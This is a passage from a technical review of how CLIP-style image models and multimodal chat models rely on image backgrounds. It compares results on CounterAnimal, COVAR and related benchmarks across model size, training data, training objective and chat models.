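Almost every model's error rate nearly doubled on the hard photographs. Larger models made fewer mistakes to begin with, so their accuracy dropped by fewer points, and the drop for ViT-bigG/14 is less than half that for ViT-B/32. Wang and colleagues conclude from the smaller drop that larger models are more robust. The results are good evidence that larger models are more accurate in unusual settings, but the similar increase in error rates makes them poor evidence that larger models depend less on the usual settings.

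COVAR supports this reading. The next table combines results from the two benchmarks for models that appear in both. The last column is each model's error rate on edited backgrounds multiplied by the share of those errors that were background-driven.

| Model | Training data | CounterAnimal drop | COVAR accuracy | Background-driven errors, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 16.0 | 59.7% | 6.8% |
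| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 12.6 | 60.2% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 10.6 | 61.6% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 15.1 | 56.5% | 7.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 10.2 | 59.1% | 6.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 62.2% | 5.9% |

In the first three rows, only the size changes. CounterAnimal's drop shrinks by a third, but background-driven errors stay at about the same level.

Larger models seem better at telling an object from its usual surroundings. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP models rank photographs of a class above images that show only a misleading cue for it, and larger models consistently did better. This is compatible with the finding that stronger networks get more information from backgrounds alone, since a model can give an empty beach a high score for "seagull" and still score a real seagull higher.

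Patch size had a less consistent effect, although Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. In models trained on DataComp, the background accounted for 14.2% of errors in ViT-B/16, which has the smaller patches, and 23.6% in ViT-B/32. But in OpenAI's versions, it accounted for 15.6% of errors in ViT-B/16 and 14.0% in ViT-B/32.

Newer models don't always make fewer background-driven errors either. One of the larger versions of SigLIP 2, the successor to the CLIP-like SigLIP, reached 63.3% accuracy on edited backgrounds, compared with 57.5% for the original SigLIP, but background-driven errors rose from 7.0% to 9.3% of answers. The two models also differ in size, so the newer training method may not be responsible. Similarly, on ImageNet-9, recent networks had smaller total drops than the ResNet-50 of 2020, but hardly smaller background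 gaps.

### Training data, with the model held fixed

Choosing training data more carefully has helped more than adding data. For ViT-L/14, increasing the training set from 400 million LAION images to two billion reduced the CounterAnimal drop from 17.6 to 16.0 points. With DataComp, a more strictly filtered collection about half the size of the larger LAION set, the drop was 9.4 points. The DataComp model also had the fewest background-driven errors of the ViT-L/14 models in COVAR, though by only about a point.

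Here too, better data raised accuracy on easy photographs. The error rate was still nearly twice as high on hard ones, so filtering the data may have helped mainly by making the models better at recognising animals in general.

The data used in the last stage of training also matters. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports a test that keeps CLIP's image network fixed and trains a new final layer on ImageNet's labels. Relative to its overall accuracy, the resulting classifier did significantly worse on photographs without the usual cues than CLIP did when matching images to class names. The image features were the same in both cases, so the new layer must have put more weight on those cues.

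### The training objective

CLIP learns by matching images with their captions, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from class labels. Wang and colleagues compared the two objectives using the same data and starting networks. They made a dataset of COCO objects in nine classes, with each class tied to a particular background colour in 80% of the training images. They then trained CLIP networks further, either by caption matching or with an ordinary classification layer, and tested them on images where the link between class and colour was broken. Caption matching did not meaningfully reduce reliance on the background colour, even when the captions named it.

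They also prove that caption matching can learn the background in a simplified setting. Each image has one object feature of strength 1 and one background feature of strength μ, which agrees with the class in a proportion p of the training images. With σ and τ as the spreads of the two features, the error rate on images with mismatched backgrounds is, for a large enough training set, at least about

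1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²τ²).

Φ(κ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below κ. If μ is 2, σ is 1, τ is 0.5 and p is close to 1, then κ is −0.4 and the model gets at least 66% of mismatched images wrong. With matching backgrounds, it gets about 98% right. The proof assumes that the background feature is stronger than the object feature and almost always agrees with the class, so it shows that caption matching can fail, but not how often it does. It also doesn't compare caption matching with ordinary training, so the evidence that the two objectives are equally vulnerable comes from the experiment.

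Other comparisons change several things at once. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. A modified version, CLIPpy, was less sensitive to the background, although it was trained on 12 million pairs instead of 400 million. Lower sensitivity therefore doesn't require more data, but the two models also differ in method. In RIVAL10, CLIP and adversarially trained networks had lower relative foreground sensitivity than ordinary classifiers, but that score measures the response to noise rather than to a new scene.

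### Multimodal chat models

Chat models that accept images usually connect an image network, often CLIP's, to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per photograph. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7%, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. These drops of 8 and 10 points are smaller than those of most CLIP models. As a proportion of its correct answers, however, LLaVA-1.5 lost 25%, compared with 18% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14.

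A chat model's mistakes may also have little to do with what its image network detects. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained a simple classifier on LLaVA-1.5's image features, and it identified 91.9% of dog breeds correctly. The chat model itself identified 19.9%. When a model already fails this often to produce the right breed name, a strange background can't lower its accuracy much further.

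Removing the background can raise or lower a chat model's accuracy. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), a LLaVA model recognised 62% of objects in full scenes and 71% with the background masked, while InternVL fell from 91% to 76%. Only the more accurate model benefited from the background, and masking it narrowed the gap between the two from 29 percentage points to 5.

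Chat models may also base their answers on what usually goes with a scene or subject. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that removing the background raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 21 points on altered pictures of familiar subjects. However, the models were asked to count, and a model that miscounts an animal's legs can still recognise the animal.

*ORIC* (2025) tested whether models can tell that an object is present in a scene where it is unexpected, or absent from one where it is expected. On these questions, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B both scored about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions, GPT-5 scored 100% and Qwen3-VL-8B about 98%. But the two sets of questions concern different objects, and an unexpected object may also be smaller or harder to see, so the 40-point difference doesn't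 measure background reliance alone.
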